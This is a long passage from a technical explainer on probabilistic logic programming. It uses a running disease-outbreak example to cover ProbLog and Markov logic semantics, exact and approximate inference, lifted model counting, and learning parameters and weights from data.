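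2. That world satisfies one of the two weighted rules for each fact. The exponential turns the sum of logarithms into the familiar product of p for true facts and 1 − p for false ones.
3. These products add up to 1 over all choices, so the normalising constant has no effect.
4. Every other world breaks a strict rule or is not a stable model, and has probability zero.

A second theorem shows that a Markov logic network can be translated into LPMLN without changing its distribution. The translation turns each weighted formula into a weighted constraint and adds rules that allow any statement to be true without a derivation.

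The ProbLog theorem depends on each choice having only one stable model. In the parcel program of the previous section, the positive test f has the label 0.4, and if f is false there are two stable models, one where Ana stays home and one where Ben does. Lee and Wang's translation gives a score of 0.4 to the world with f and 0.6 to each of the two worlds without it. The scores add up to 1.6, so the probability of f drops from 0.4 to 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

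Rückschloß and Weitkämper treat shifts of this kind as a defect for causal reasoning. One of their examples can be read as being about the weather. The statement "it rains" has weight ln 2 and therefore probability 2/3. If we add the rule that the sprinkler runs when it doesn't rain, also with weight ln 2, the probability of rain falls to 4/7. They prove that rules about effects never change the probabilities of causes in a stratified ProbLog program. They also propose a different semantics for LPMLN that works through the statements in causal order and normalises at each step, which keeps the probability of rain at 2/3.

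### Recursion, mutual influence and soft constraints

Logic programs are better than Markov logic for recursive definitions, such as "X influences Y if they are friends, or if X influences someone who influences Y". A logic program derives only the influence that follows from the friendships, while Markov logic also allows a world where everybody influences everybody.

Lee and Wang show that translating a program into Markov logic can require adding two kinds of formula. For the outbreak, the first is a strict formula stating that every infected person had an exposure or an infected contact who transmits. That formula alone would still allow Ana and Ben to be each other's only source, so a second must state that if both are infected, at least one had an outside exposure. Each group of statements that could support one another needs a formula of the second kind, so programs without such cycles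 need only the first.

Markov logic is more convenient when influence has no direction. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends and only the formula about friends' smoking habits applies. Grounding it in both orders penalises a mismatch by a total of 2.2, so the two agree with probability 0.90, while each still smokes with probability 0.5. A non-smoking friend makes a person less likely to smoke, just as a smoking friend makes it more likely. In a program without negation, a friend can supply a reason to smoke but never a reason not to. A modeller could add a shared cause for both habits, but this becomes awkward in a network of many overlapping friendships.

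Soft constraints also help to combine sources that disagree. In an example from Lee and Wang, one database lists Jo as a resident bird and another lists Jo as a migratory bird, but a strict rule forbids a bird from being both. In ordinary logic, every statement would follow from this contradiction. With weights of 2 and 1 for the two entries, Jo is resident with probability 0.67, migratory with probability 0.24 and neither with probability 0.09, so Jo is a bird with probability 0.91. The example uses LPMLN, but Markov logic handles conflicting entries in the same way.

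*Recursive Random Fields* explains that Markov logic softens only the list of formulas and the word "every" at the front of each one, leaving everything inside a formula strictly logical. With the formula "everyone smokes", each non-smoker therefore makes a town a little less probable. But "someone smokes" is either true or false, so a town with one smoker satisfies it as fully as a town with a hundred. The paper proposes letting a network use smaller Markov logic networks in place of formulas.

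## What it costs to compute exact probabilities

Exact systems avoid listing all the possible worlds by working with the ways a query can be true. These ways can overlap, as Ben's two possible sources of infection did, which complicates the calculation.

### Why one cannot add up the proofs

Suppose that Carla (c) joins Ana and Ben, and that only Ana may have had an outside exposure, with probability 0.1. The infection passes with probability 0.3 from Ana to Ben, from Ben to Carla and from Ana to Carla. Carla's infection then has two proofs. In the first, Ana was exposed and infects Carla directly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In the second, Ana was exposed and infects Ben, who infects Carla, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009.

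As in Ben's case, the sum, 0.039, double-counts the worlds in which both routes work. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0027, and subtracting this gives the correct probability, 0.0363.

Treating the two proofs as independent events gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.991 = 0.0387, which is also wrong. Both proofs depend on Ana's exposure, so if one holds, the other is much more likely to hold. Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.03 × 0.009 = 0.00027 that both hold, a tenth of the correct value.

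Subtracting the overlaps works for two proofs, but with n proofs there can be 2^n − 1 terms to add and subtract, which is 1,023 for ten proofs. Kimmig and colleagues mention an earlier system, HySpirit, that worked this way and could reportedly handle about ten proofs. The alternative is to rewrite the proofs to be mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities can be added. If we add to the second proof the condition that Ana does not transmit to Carla, its probability becomes 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0063, and the total is 0.03 + 0.0063 = 0.0363. ProbLog does this rewriting automatically, whereas PRISM leaves it to the programmer.

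### From the program to a circuit

For Carla, the standard method has five steps:

1. Find the relevant rules. The system starts from the query and works backwards through the rules, as Prolog does. If the town has a thousand other people but no chain of contacts leads from them to Carla, they never enter the computation.
2. Ground those rules, so that only statements about Ana, Ben and Carla remain.
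3. Turn the result into a formula without variables. Write e for Ana's exposure, and ab, bc and ac for the three transmissions. Carla is infected if (e and ac) or (e and ab and bc).
4. Compile the formula into a form that has no overlaps.
5. Replace the statements by their probabilities and calculate.

The third step turns probabilistic inference into weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all assignments that make the formula true. An assignment's weight is the product of p for each true fact and 1 − p for each false one. In this example, five of the sixteen assignments make the formula true. In four of them Ana had an exposure and transmits to Carla directly, and in the fifth only the route through Ben works.

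Computing exact probabilities in Markov logic reduces to the same task. Each grounding of a weighted formula gets a new statement that is true exactly when the grounding is true. This statement has weight e^w if true and 1 if false, where w is the formula's weight. The weighted model count is then the normalising constant Z. For the single person and the rule about smoking and cancer in the previous section, Z is 3 × 4.48 + 1, or about 14.45.

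One can also get a formula without listing all the proofs, by translating the rules directly. For example, "Carla is infected" becomes equivalent to "ac and Ana is infected, or bc and Ben is infected". This keeps the formula short when a few rules have very many proofs. If people can infect each other in a circle, however, the translation needs the extra formulas that rule out infections without a source.

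For the fourth step, Kimmig and colleagues use binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram asks about one fact at a time, always in the same order, and follows a different branch for each answer until it reaches "true" or "false". Asking about all four facts in every case would take a tree with fifteen questions. The diagram merges identical parts of the tree and drops any question whose answer makes no difference, which leaves four:

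- Did Ana have an exposure? If not, the answer is false.
- If so, does she transmit to Carla? If she does, the answer is true.
- If not, does she transmit to Ben? If not, the answer is false.
- If so, does Ben transmit to Carla? The answer is whatever this one is.

Read from the bottom up, the diagram is a circuit of multiplications and additions. The lowest step multiplies the chance of transmission from Ana to Ben by the chance of transmission from Ben to Carla, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The next step multiplies this by the 0.7 chance that Ana does not infect Carla directly, which gives 0.063. The circuit then adds the 0.3 chance that she does, for a total of 0.363. The top step multiplies this total by the 0.1 chance of Ana's exposure, which gives 0.0363.

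The calculation visits each part of the circuit once, so its running time is linear in the size of the circuit. The circuit also remains valid when the probabilities change. If the chance of transmission rises from 0.3 to 0.4 everywhere, the same four steps give 0.0496 without recompilation. This helps in learning, where a system evaluates the same queries repeatedly with slightly different parameters.

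### What makes the arithmetic correct

Two properties of the circuit let us replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. The first is determinism, which means that the inputs of an addition can never be true together. In Carla's circuit, the addition combines a case where Ana transmits to her with a case where Ana doesn't. The original proofs can be true together, which is why adding their probabilities gave 0.039.

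The second is decomposability, which means that the inputs of a multiplication share no facts. Since the facts are independent, inputs that share none are independent too, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Without this property, a circuit could multiply by Ana's 0.1 twice, although she had only one chance of exposure.

Decision diagrams have both properties by construction, as do more flexible circuits. If a query depends on outbreaks in two separate towns, such a circuit can compute each town's probability separately and multiply the results, whereas a decision diagram has to put the questions about both towns in a single order. Nampally and Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Lifted Explanations*, note that the second version of ProbLog compiles programs into two such types of circuit, d-DNNFs and SDDs.

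### Other answers from the same circuit

One can also replace the numbers and operations in a circuit with those of another semiring. A semiring is a set of values with two operations that obey the usual laws of addition and multiplication, though subtraction and division need not exist. Probabilities with ordinary addition and multiplication are one example.

If we keep multiplication but replace addition with taking the larger value, the circuit finds the most probable world in which Carla is infected. The branch where Ana infects Carla directly leaves out whether Ana infects Ben and whether Ben would infect Carla. This doesn't affect the ordinary sum, because the probabilities of the two outcomes of each omitted event add up to 1. For a maximum, we have to multiply by the probability of the more likely outcome of each omitted event. The direct branch then has the value 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7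 × 0.7 = 0.0147, against 0.0063 for the route through Ben. So in the most probable world, Ana had an exposure and transmits to Carla but not to Ben, and Ben would not have transmitted to Carla.

A system that needs only the single most probable proof doesn't need a circuit, because it never adds the probabilities of overlapping proofs. Kimmig and colleagues search the proofs and abandon any partial proof whose probability falls below that of the best complete proof found so far.

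Another semiring yields gradients, which measure how much an answer changes when a parameter changes. Each value is now a pair: a probability and its rate of change. Pairs are added part by part, and they multiply according to the product rule of calculus:

```
(p, p′) × (q, q′) = (p × q, p × q′ + p′ × q)
```

To find the effect of Ana's chance of directly infecting Carla, we enter (0.3, 1) for "ac is true", (0.7, −1) for "ac is false", and a zero rate of change for everything else. The addition gives (0.363, 0.91), and the circuit's output is (0.0363, 0.091). Lowering that chance from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce Carla's risk by 0.0091. The same calculation for Ana's transmission to Ben gives a rate of 0.021, so preventing direct contact between Ana and Carla would reduce Carla's risk more than preventing contact between Ana and Ben. Training by gradient descent uses these rates of change.

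### Why compilation can blow up

Evaluating a circuit takes little computation, so any difficulty lies in building it. The order of questions in a decision diagram can greatly affect its size. Suppose an infection can spread from Ana to Carla through any of twenty intermediaries, each with one probability of catching it from Ana and another of passing it on. If both questions about one intermediary come before any about the next, the diagram needs 42 nodes, leaving aside Ana's exposure. If all the questions about who catches the infection come before those about who passes it on, the diagram has to keep every combination of answers to the first set distinct, and it needs about 2.1 million nodes.

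A good order doesn't always exist, and no better kind of circuit will solve the problem in general. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where checking any one solution is easy, such as counting the assignments that make a formula true. If each of a program's n facts has probability 0.5, the probability of a query times 2^n is the number of assignments that make the query true. Exact inference is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. A method that always built small circuits quickly would solve all of these problems quickly, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

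Infection through a network is one of the hard cases. Kimmig and colleagues point out that finding the probability that two points are connected in a network with unreliable links is a classic #P-complete problem, as Leslie Valiant showed in 1979. The two outbreak rules never change, so the difficulty comes entirely from the contacts.

This is also a worst-case result. Kimmig and colleagues say that decision diagrams scale to tens of thousands of proofs, but that even a network with a few dozen links can easily have around a million paths between two points. The biological network they wanted to query had about six million links. In *DNF Sampling for ProbLog Inference*, Shterionov, Kimmig and colleagues (2010) write that the number of proofs can be exponential in the number of facts, and that even after a system has collected them all, the diagram can outgrow the available memory.

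### Bounds from an unfinished search

A system that can't finish computing an exact probability can still give guaranteed bounds on it. The probability that at least one of the proofs found so far holds is a lower bound, because further proofs can only add worlds in which the query is true. For an upper bound, the system can treat every unfinished proof as if it had succeeded.

Suppose the search for Carla has completed the direct proof and has found only one requirement of the other, that Ben transmits to Carla. The lower bound is 0.03. The upper bound is 0.321, the probability that the direct proof holds or Ben transmits to Carla. The next step adds the requirement that Ana transmits to Ben, which lowers the upper bound to 0.117. The last step adds Ana's exposure, and both bounds become 0.0363. Such a method is called anytime because the interval is valid whenever the user stops the search.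 Kimmig and colleagues run the search until the interval is as narrow as the user asked for.

Reasons why a query might be false also give upper bounds on its probability. Ana has no exposure with probability 0.9, and in that case Carla can't be infected, so this reason alone shows that Carla's risk is at most 0.1. In *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Renkens, Kimmig and De Raedt (2015) search for the most probable reasons why the query might be true and why it might be false, until time runs out. Their improvement is to leave most of the program out at first. A statement such as "Ben is infected" starts as a placeholder that doesn't lower the probability of a reason that uses it, and the system looks up the statement's rules only if the best reason found so far depends on it. Filling in a placeholder can only add requirements, so it never makes a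 reason more probable. If the most probable reason has no placeholders left, it is therefore also the most probable one in the full program.

Renkens and colleagues tested the method on 500 queries in a biological network, with fifteen minutes per query, against their own earlier method and a competitor that reasons forward from the facts:

| Gap between upper and lower bound | Lazy search | Forward reasoning | Earlier method |
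|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 89 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.25 | 272 | 207 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 139 | 263 | 0 |
| No information | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The lazy method clearly did best, but it came close to an exact answer for fewer than one query in five. For 139 queries, the gap between the bounds was at least 0.25. Such bounds are always correct, but they may be too wide to be useful.

When a system has to answer very many queries, it may be more practical to use only the k most probable proofs, with k fixed in advance. Kimmig and colleagues give an example with four proofs, where the most probable one alone gives 0.72, the top two give 0.796, the top three give 0.828, and all four give the exact answer, 0.831. This method gives only a lower bound, so a user who stops at k = 2 cannot tell how far 0.796 is from the exact answer.

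### Sampling, with an error and a confidence level

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, but it works on much larger programs. The system draws each fact at random according to its probability, checks whether the query follows, and repeats. The fraction of samples in which the query follows estimates the query's probability. ProbLog draws a fact only when a proof needs it, because drawing millions of irrelevant facts for every sample would take too long.

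With N samples and an estimate P, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about

```
2 × √( P × (1 − P) / N )
```

to either side. For Carla, 10,000 samples give roughly 0.036 ± 0.004. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

This formula is itself an approximation, and it fails for rare events. If a query has probability 0.0001, then 1,000 samples contain no success about 90% of the time, and the formula gives an error of exactly zero. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem. With N samples, the chance of being off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²) for every program and query. To be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, 18,445 samples are enough, however large the program is. This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns exact answers.

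An error of 0.01 is of little use, though, when the true probability is 0.0001. Shterionov and colleagues adapted a method by Richard Karp and Michael Luby that concentrates on worlds where the query is true. The system first collects all the proofs and adds up their probabilities, overlaps included, which for Carla gives 0.039. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a proof with a chance proportional to its probability. The direct proof comes up 77% of the time.
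2. Make the facts in that proof true, and draw all the others at random.
3. Accept the sample only if no earlier proof on the list also holds.

The third step ensures that each world counts only once. Samples from the direct proof always pass. Samples from the proof through Ben pass only when Ana does not also transmit to Carla, which happens 70% of the time. On average the system accepts 93.1% of samples, which gives a query probability of 0.931 × 0.039 = 0.0363. With m proofs, it accepts at least one sample in m on average, however improbable the query is. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is therefore polynomial in the size of the list of proofs.

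The method's weakness is that it requires producing that list, which can be exponentially long. In a test on blood types in a family tree of fifteen generations, the proofs exclude one another, so every sample counted and the method gave the exact probability at once. On biological networks, which have many overlapping paths, Shterionov and colleagues found that plain sampling converged better.

Conditional probabilities are harder to estimate by plain sampling. To estimate the probability that Ana was exposed given an observed pattern of infections, we have to discard every sample that doesn't show that pattern. If the pattern has probability 0.0001, we would keep about one of 10,000 samples.

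### Treating interchangeable people as a group

None of these methods uses the fact that the original rules apply to everyone alike. Suppose 20 people each have an independent 0.1 chance of an outside exposure, and the query is whether at least one of them was exposed. The probability that all 20 escaped exposure is 0.9^20, so the answer is 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.878, and there is no need to list the 2^20 (about a million) possible worlds.

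Lifted inference uses this kind of shortcut systematically. It handles a group of interchangeable objects at once, without grounding the rules for each of them.

Nampally and Ramakrishnan build lifting into the search for proofs. They extend PRISM so that a program can refer to an unspecified member of a group. Their example computes the probability that at least two of n coins come up heads. An ordinary system tries every pair of coins, which takes time proportional to n², and produces a diagram that grows with n. The lifted diagram is the same size for a hundred coins as for a million, because its nodes refer to "some coin" and "some later coin" instead of coin 1 and coin 2.

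From this diagram, the system derives equations that consider one object at a time. In terms of exposures, let h(k) be the probability that at least one of k people had one, and f(k) the probability that at least two did. Then

```
h(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 × h(k − 1)
f(k) = 0.1 × h(k − 1) + 0.9 × f(k − 1)
```

with h(0) = f(0) = 0. The first equation has the solution 1 − 0.9^k, and the second gives f(20) = 0.608. Solving such equations step by step takes time proportional to the number of people, and sometimes, as with h, there is a formula that gives the answer directly.

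### Which rules allow this

Weighted first-order model counting is a general form of the problem. The input is a first-order sentence, a number of objects n, and two weights for each relation, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. The result is the total weight of all worlds over n objects that satisfy the sentence.

Kuang, Kůla and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms*, give an example that one can solve by hand. For the outbreak, the sentence could be "if X is a superspreader, then X transmits to every Y", where Y may also be X. Being a superspreader has weight 3, transmitting has weight 2, and their negations have weight 1. Suppose there are n people. If X is a superspreader, all n transmissions from X must be true, which contributes 3 × 2^n. If not, each transmission may be true or false, which contributes (2 + 1)^n.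 The choices for different people are independent, so the total is (3 × 2^n + 3^n)^n.

People usually do affect one another, as in the rule "contacts of infected people are infected". With 20 people, there are 20 statements about infection and 380 about contact between different people, and so 2^400 worlds. Yet if we know that exactly k people are infected, the rule only forbids contact from each of these k to each of the other 20 − k. All other contacts are free. The number of worlds that obey the rule is therefore

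```
Σ C(20, k) × 2^(380 − k(20 − k))
```

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose who is infected. A sum of 21 terms replaces the 2^400 worlds.

The same idea works for every sentence with at most two variables. Once we know each person's type, meaning everything that is true of that person alone, each pair of people contributes a factor that depends only on their two types, so we only need to consider how many people have each type. If there are p types, a standard algorithm takes time proportional to n^p.

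A class of sentences is domain-liftable if, once any sentence in the class and its weights are fixed, one can compute the count in time polynomial in the number of objects. Sentences with two variables have this property. A rule like "friends of friends are friends" has three variables and links three pairs of people, so the pairs no longer vary separately. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Paul Beame and others that sentences with three variables are not domain-liftable in general, provided that #P1 is not contained in FP. #P1 contains the #P problems whose only input is a number n, written as n identical strokes, and FP contains the functions computable in polynomial time. If #P1 were contained in FP, the complexity classes E and NE would be equal. A computer could then solve in exponential time any problem whose solutions it can check in exponential time, which most complexity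 theorists doubt.

Under this result, some sentences with three variables can still be tractable. Sentences with two variables can be slow to compute in practice, because ten types already give a running time of n^10 and the number of types can grow exponentially with the number of relations.

Lifting also requires interchangeable objects. The count above is the same for any 20 people because nothing distinguishes them. If the health authority has a list of who met whom, each person has a different place in the network, and the shortcut no longer works. The outbreak's transmission rule has only two variables, but applying it to an arbitrary contact network leads back to Valiant's problem. In a logic program, the rule is also recursive, and the two-variable sentence doesn't include the formulas that exclude circular infections. So the theorem doesn't directly cover the program even when everyone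 is interchangeable.

### Counting, remainders and order

Much recent work looks for things one can add to two-variable sentences without losing the polynomial running time:

| Sentences | Polynomial in the number of objects? |
|---|---|
| Two variables | yes |
| Two variables, with "exactly k", "at least k" or "at most k" | yes |
| The same, with remainders such as "an even number" | yes |
| Two variables with counting, and one linear order | yes |
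| The same, plus the "next element" relation of a second order | yes |
| Two variables and two linear orders | no, unless #P1 is in FP |
| Three variables | not in general, unless #P1 is in FP |

The second row covers sentences like "everyone has exactly five contacts". Ondřej Kuželka showed in 2021 that these are domain-liftable, but his proof translates each sentence into many simpler problems, and the translation is slow. Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*, avoid the translation with an algorithm that adds people one at a time and tracks how many people of each type have no contacts so far, how many have one, and so on up to five. For this sentence, the running time is at most proportional to n^12, where n is the number of people. The best earlier bound had an exponent of about 36. If the running time does grow as n^12, doubling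 the number of people still multiplies it by 4,096.

Sun and colleagues gave each run up to 10,000 seconds. For networks in which everyone has exactly five contacts, the two earlier methods handled at most 35 and 44 people, while the new algorithm handled substantially more. The researchers ran each case only once and had to rewrite one of the competing programs themselves, so small differences in time mean little. But the differences they report are mostly large and grow with the number of people.

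Sun and colleagues also gave the first proof of polynomial running time for sentences about remainders, such as "everyone has an even number of contacts". One could write this without remainders as "zero, or two, or four" and so on, but the sentence would get longer as the population grows, and the running time would no longer be polynomial. The only change to their algorithm is that it counts contacts up to a fixed number and then starts again from zero. The same language can express the probability of an odd number of heads in three tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, which is 14/27. No earlier lifted method handled remainders, so they compared their algorithm with two programs that ground the sentence first, one exact and one approximate. Their algorithm again handled far more objects than either.

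Order matters when the objects are days, generations or places in a queue. Stating that "earlier than" is an order takes three variables, because one has to say that if X is earlier than Y and Y is earlier than Z, then X is earlier than Z. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (Tóth, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the order into the language instead of describing it with a sentence, and proves that one such order keeps the running time polynomial.

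Models of sequences mostly need to refer to the previous element, for example to make today's weather depend on yesterday's. Defining "previous" in terms of the order makes the computation very slow. *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025) solves this problem by adding the elements in order and recording the type of the latest one. In the paper's test on networks made of a ring with random shortcuts, the new algorithm finished within a few seconds for 500 nodes, while two older ones could not reach a dozen. On 28 school-competition problems about arrangements, such as seating eight people around a table with two of them apart, it solved most within one second and nearly all within 100 seconds, while the better of the older algorithms solved half within 100 seconds.

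If the algorithm stores the last k types, a model can refer k steps back, and the running time remains polynomial for any fixed k. Tóth and colleagues point out that this also covers grids of fixed width and any length, because one can number the cells row by row and refer back by one row's width.

Adding a second order makes the worlds hard to count. With two orders, such as people's ages and their arrival times, a two-variable sentence can describe a full grid that grows in both directions. Kuang and colleagues show that such a grid can encode the steps of an arbitrary computation, with each row standing for one moment in time, so counting the worlds would solve every problem in #P1. If the sentence can refer only to who arrived immediately after whom, and not to who arrived earlier in general, the worlds can again be counted in polynomial time. Tóth and colleagues leave open how much more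 of the second order a sentence can use before counting becomes hard.

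## Learning probabilities and rules from data

The probabilities in the outbreak program so far were invented. A learning system instead looks for the values that make the recorded data most probable, called maximum-likelihood estimates. How hard they are to find depends mainly on how much information is missing from the records.

### Counting, when nothing is hidden

Suppose a health authority has records on 1,000 pairs of people like Ana and Ben that show every exposure. If 200 of the 2,000 people were exposed, a program with exposure probability e gives these records the probability e^200 × (1 − e)^1800, times factors that don't contain e. This product is largest at e = 200/2,000 = 0.1, so the best estimate is the observed frequency. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013), which presents the second version of ProbLog, pools all groundings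 of a fact in this way.

Each pair has to come from a separate run of the program. Sato and Kameya point out that two statements within one program are different random variables, not two draws of the same one, so multiplying their probabilities does not give a likelihood.

Learning is easy in principle when records are complete, but software doesn't always use this. De Faria (2017), in *Speeding-up ProbLog's Parameter Learning*, found that ProbLog ran its slow general algorithm even on complete data, and that handling this case separately sped up learning by orders of magnitude. The general algorithm exists because complete records are rare. In the outbreak, for example, nobody can observe whether Ana would have transmitted an infection she never had.

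### Expectation maximisation, when causes are hidden

Suppose the records contain only Ben's status. Expectation maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the parameters, uses it to estimate the missing values, and then counts those estimates as if they were observed data.

Take the original numbers as the guess, 0.1 for exposure and 0.3 for transmission. Ben is infected with probability 0.127. The cases in which he had an exposure himself have a total probability of 0.1, so if he is infected, the chance that he had one is 0.1/0.127 = 0.787. The cases in which he is infected and Ana would transmit to him add up to 0.057, which gives 0.057/0.127 = 0.449. The same calculation works for pairs in which Ben stays healthy:

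| Hidden fact | If Ben is infected | If Ben is not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Ben had an exposure | 0.787 | 0 |
| Ana had an exposure | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Ana would transmit to Ben | 0.449 | 0.278 |

If Ben is infected in 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the expected number of exposures is 200 × (0.787 + 0.291) + 800 × 0.072, or about 273. Dividing by 2,000 people gives a new exposure probability of 0.137. The expected number of pairs in which Ana would transmit is 200 × 0.449 + 800 × 0.278, or about 312, so the new transmission probability is 0.312. The program now gives Ben a 0.174 probability of infection, closer to the observed 0.2 than the original 0.127. EM repeats these two steps until the probabilities barely change.

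The likelihood of the data can never fall from one round to the next. Write d for the data, h for a way of filling in the hidden facts, θ for the old parameters and θ′ for the new ones. Then

```
P(d | θ′) / P(d | θ) = Σ P(h | d, θ) × [ P(h, d | θ′) / P(h, d | θ) ]
```

where the sum runs over every h that is possible under θ. (If θ′ allowed further ones, the left side could only be larger.) The right side is an average of ratios, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Counting with the expected counts picks the θ′ that makes this average of logarithms as large as possible. Keeping the old parameters would make it zero, so the best choice can't make it negative, and the likelihood stays the same or rises.

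This proof assumes exact posterior probabilities. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs by Searching the Clause Space* (Bellodi and Riguzzi, 2013) describes EMBLEM, an EM system that computes them in two passes over each decision diagram. For recursive programs like the outbreak program, EMBLEM cuts off derivations at a fixed depth, so the guarantee applies only to the program limited to that depth.

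EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a distant set of numbers would fit better. It also gets stuck if the initial guess for transmission is exactly 0, because the expected number of transmissions is then 0 in every round, whatever the data show. ProbLog therefore starts from random numbers. Bellodi and Riguzzi mention a related method, RIB, that avoids some of EM's local maxima, but say that EMBLEM does better when the training examples involve different sets of objects.

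A learned probability of 0 is also ambiguous because ProbLog's EM algorithm assigns 0 to a fact when none of the records has any bearing on it. The 0 can therefore mean either that the fact is never true or that nobody collected data about it.

If a program has several stable models for one choice of facts, the likelihood is an interval. *Symbolic Parameter Learning in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) describes an EM algorithm for such programs that maximises either the upper or the lower bounds. The user has to choose which bounds to maximise, and the learned probabilities can depend on that choice.

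### Different numbers, equally good fit

Even a perfect optimiser can't recover the true parameters from Ben's status alone. With exposure probability e and transmission probability t, Ben is infected with probability

```
e + (1 − e) × e × t
```

This is 0.127 both for e = 0.1 and t = 0.3 and for e = 0.127 and t = 0. Every e between about 0.066 and 0.127 has a t that gives the same value. With more records of the same kind, we could estimate this value more precisely but could never distinguish between these programs.

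Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) defines the hidden-variable version of the problem, in which different parameters give every possible observation the same probability but could be told apart if the hidden variables were also observed.

EM produces no warning about this. When Ben is infected in 200 of 1,000 pairs, starting from e = 0.1 and t = 0.3 gives e = 0.158 and t = 0.320, while starting from e = 0.1 and t = 0.9 gives e = 0.111 and t = 0.901. Both programs predict the observed 20% exactly, and in both the learned transmission probability t stays close to the initial guess.

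Someone who reads these numbers as facts about the disease could make a bad decision. Keeping Ana and Ben apart would cut Ben's risk from 0.20 to 0.16 under one program and to 0.11 under the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either figure. Both programs make the same predictions about Ben's status when no one intervenes, so testing their accuracy on similar records wouldn't reveal the problem.

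Recording Ana's status as well solves the problem in this example. The probability that neither person is infected is (1 − e)², which determines e. The probability that both are infected is e² + 2e(1 − e)t, which then determines t. If the observed shares are 0.81 and 0.064, the only solution is e = 0.1 and t = 0.3.

This works because Ana and Ben share their parameters. If they had separate exposure probabilities, and each direction of transmission had its own probability, there would be four unknowns and only three independent frequencies. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives a similar example, in which two different sets of parameters produce the same observable distribution. It also proves that, in several small networks, otherwise non-identifiable parameters become identifiable under assumptions about how many values each variable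 can take. A reader of a learned program therefore needs to know what was recorded in the data and which assumptions are built into the rules, as well as the program's parameters. Concepts that a neural network learns inside such a program can also be non-identifiable.

### Learning weights in Markov logic

In a Markov logic network, counting can't set the weights one at a time, because each weight affects the probability of every world through the normalising constant Z. Learning adjusts all the weights together. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight of formula i is

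```
n_i(data) − E[n_i]
```

where n_i(data) is the number of true groundings in the data and E[n_i] is the number the current model expects. If the data contain more true groundings than the model expects, the weight should rise.

Suppose the only formula is smokes ⇒ cancer, and it is true of 90 out of 100 people. With a weight of 0, the model's expected count is 75, because the formula holds in three of the four worlds for each person. With a weight of 1.5, the expected count is 93. The expected count equals the observed 90 when the weight is ln 3, or about 1.10.

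For complete data, the log-likelihood of a Markov logic network is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global one. Its second derivative with respect to a formula's weight is minus the variance of that formula's count, which can't be positive, and the same holds in every direction when several weights change at once. With hidden data, EM doesn't guarantee a global maximum, and the log-likelihood of a Markov logic network with hidden statements is not concave in general.

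A global maximum doesn't guarantee unique or even finite weights. If the same formula appears twice, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If a formula could be false but never is in the data, raising its weight always improves the fit. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, use a prior that favours weights near zero, which also keeps them finite.

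The main difficulty is computing E[n_i], which requires inference over the whole network at every step. Lowd and Domingos compare ways to approximate it. One counts true groundings only in the most probable world, which can be misleading when many worlds are likely. Another averages the counts over a few samples, and they found that five were enough. With either approximation, the procedure is no longer guaranteed to reach the maximum of the true objective, even though that objective is concave.

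They also explain why learning can be slow even with a good approximation. Some formulas have far more true groundings than others, so no single step size suits all the weights. Their model for matching citations of computer science papers had 6,141 weights and over three million ground clauses, and the variances of the clause counts differed by a factor of more than 600,000. Methods that adapt the step size to each weight made learning about ten times faster, or gave more accurate models in comparable time.

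Pseudo-likelihood avoids inference. It replaces the probability of the whole world with a product of conditional probabilities, one for each ground statement's observed value given the observed values of all the others. Each factor involves only two worlds, which differ in that one statement, so the normalizing constant Z cancels.

The pseudo-likelihood estimate can differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose the 100 people are 10 smokers with cancer, 10 smokers without it, 10 non-smokers with cancer and 70 non-smokers without it. Maximum likelihood gives a weight of ln 3, because it depends only on how many people satisfy the formula, which is 90. Pseudo-likelihood gives ln 4, or about 1.39. If the 90 were spread evenly over the three worlds where the formula holds, as this model predicts, both methods would give ln 3.

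Neither weight describes the smokers well. The model predicts that three quarters of smokers have cancer with a weight of ln 3, and four fifths with ln 4, but in the data only half do. The model has only one weight to fit both smokers and non-smokers. Adding weighted formulas for "smokes" and "cancer" would let it match all four frequencies, and would also change the weight of the original rule.

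Lowd and Domingos warn that pseudo-likelihood can give poor results when a query needs a long chain of inference. During training, the values of each person's neighbours are known, but in use the system may have to infer one neighbour's status from another whose status is also unknown. The method remains common because it takes little computation. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) uses it to learn rule weights for large collections of facts, where optimising the original objective would be too difficult.

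Exact learning is tractable for some Markov logic networks. *Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* (Kuželka, 2019) gives a maximum-likelihood algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of objects when each formula has at most two variables. Earlier work had shown how to compute the slopes efficiently, but not how many steps the whole procedure would take. *Domain-Liftability of Relational Marginal Polytopes* (2020) extends the result to every Markov logic network whose constant Z is computable in polynomial time, so the exact lifted methods of the previous section can also be used for learning.

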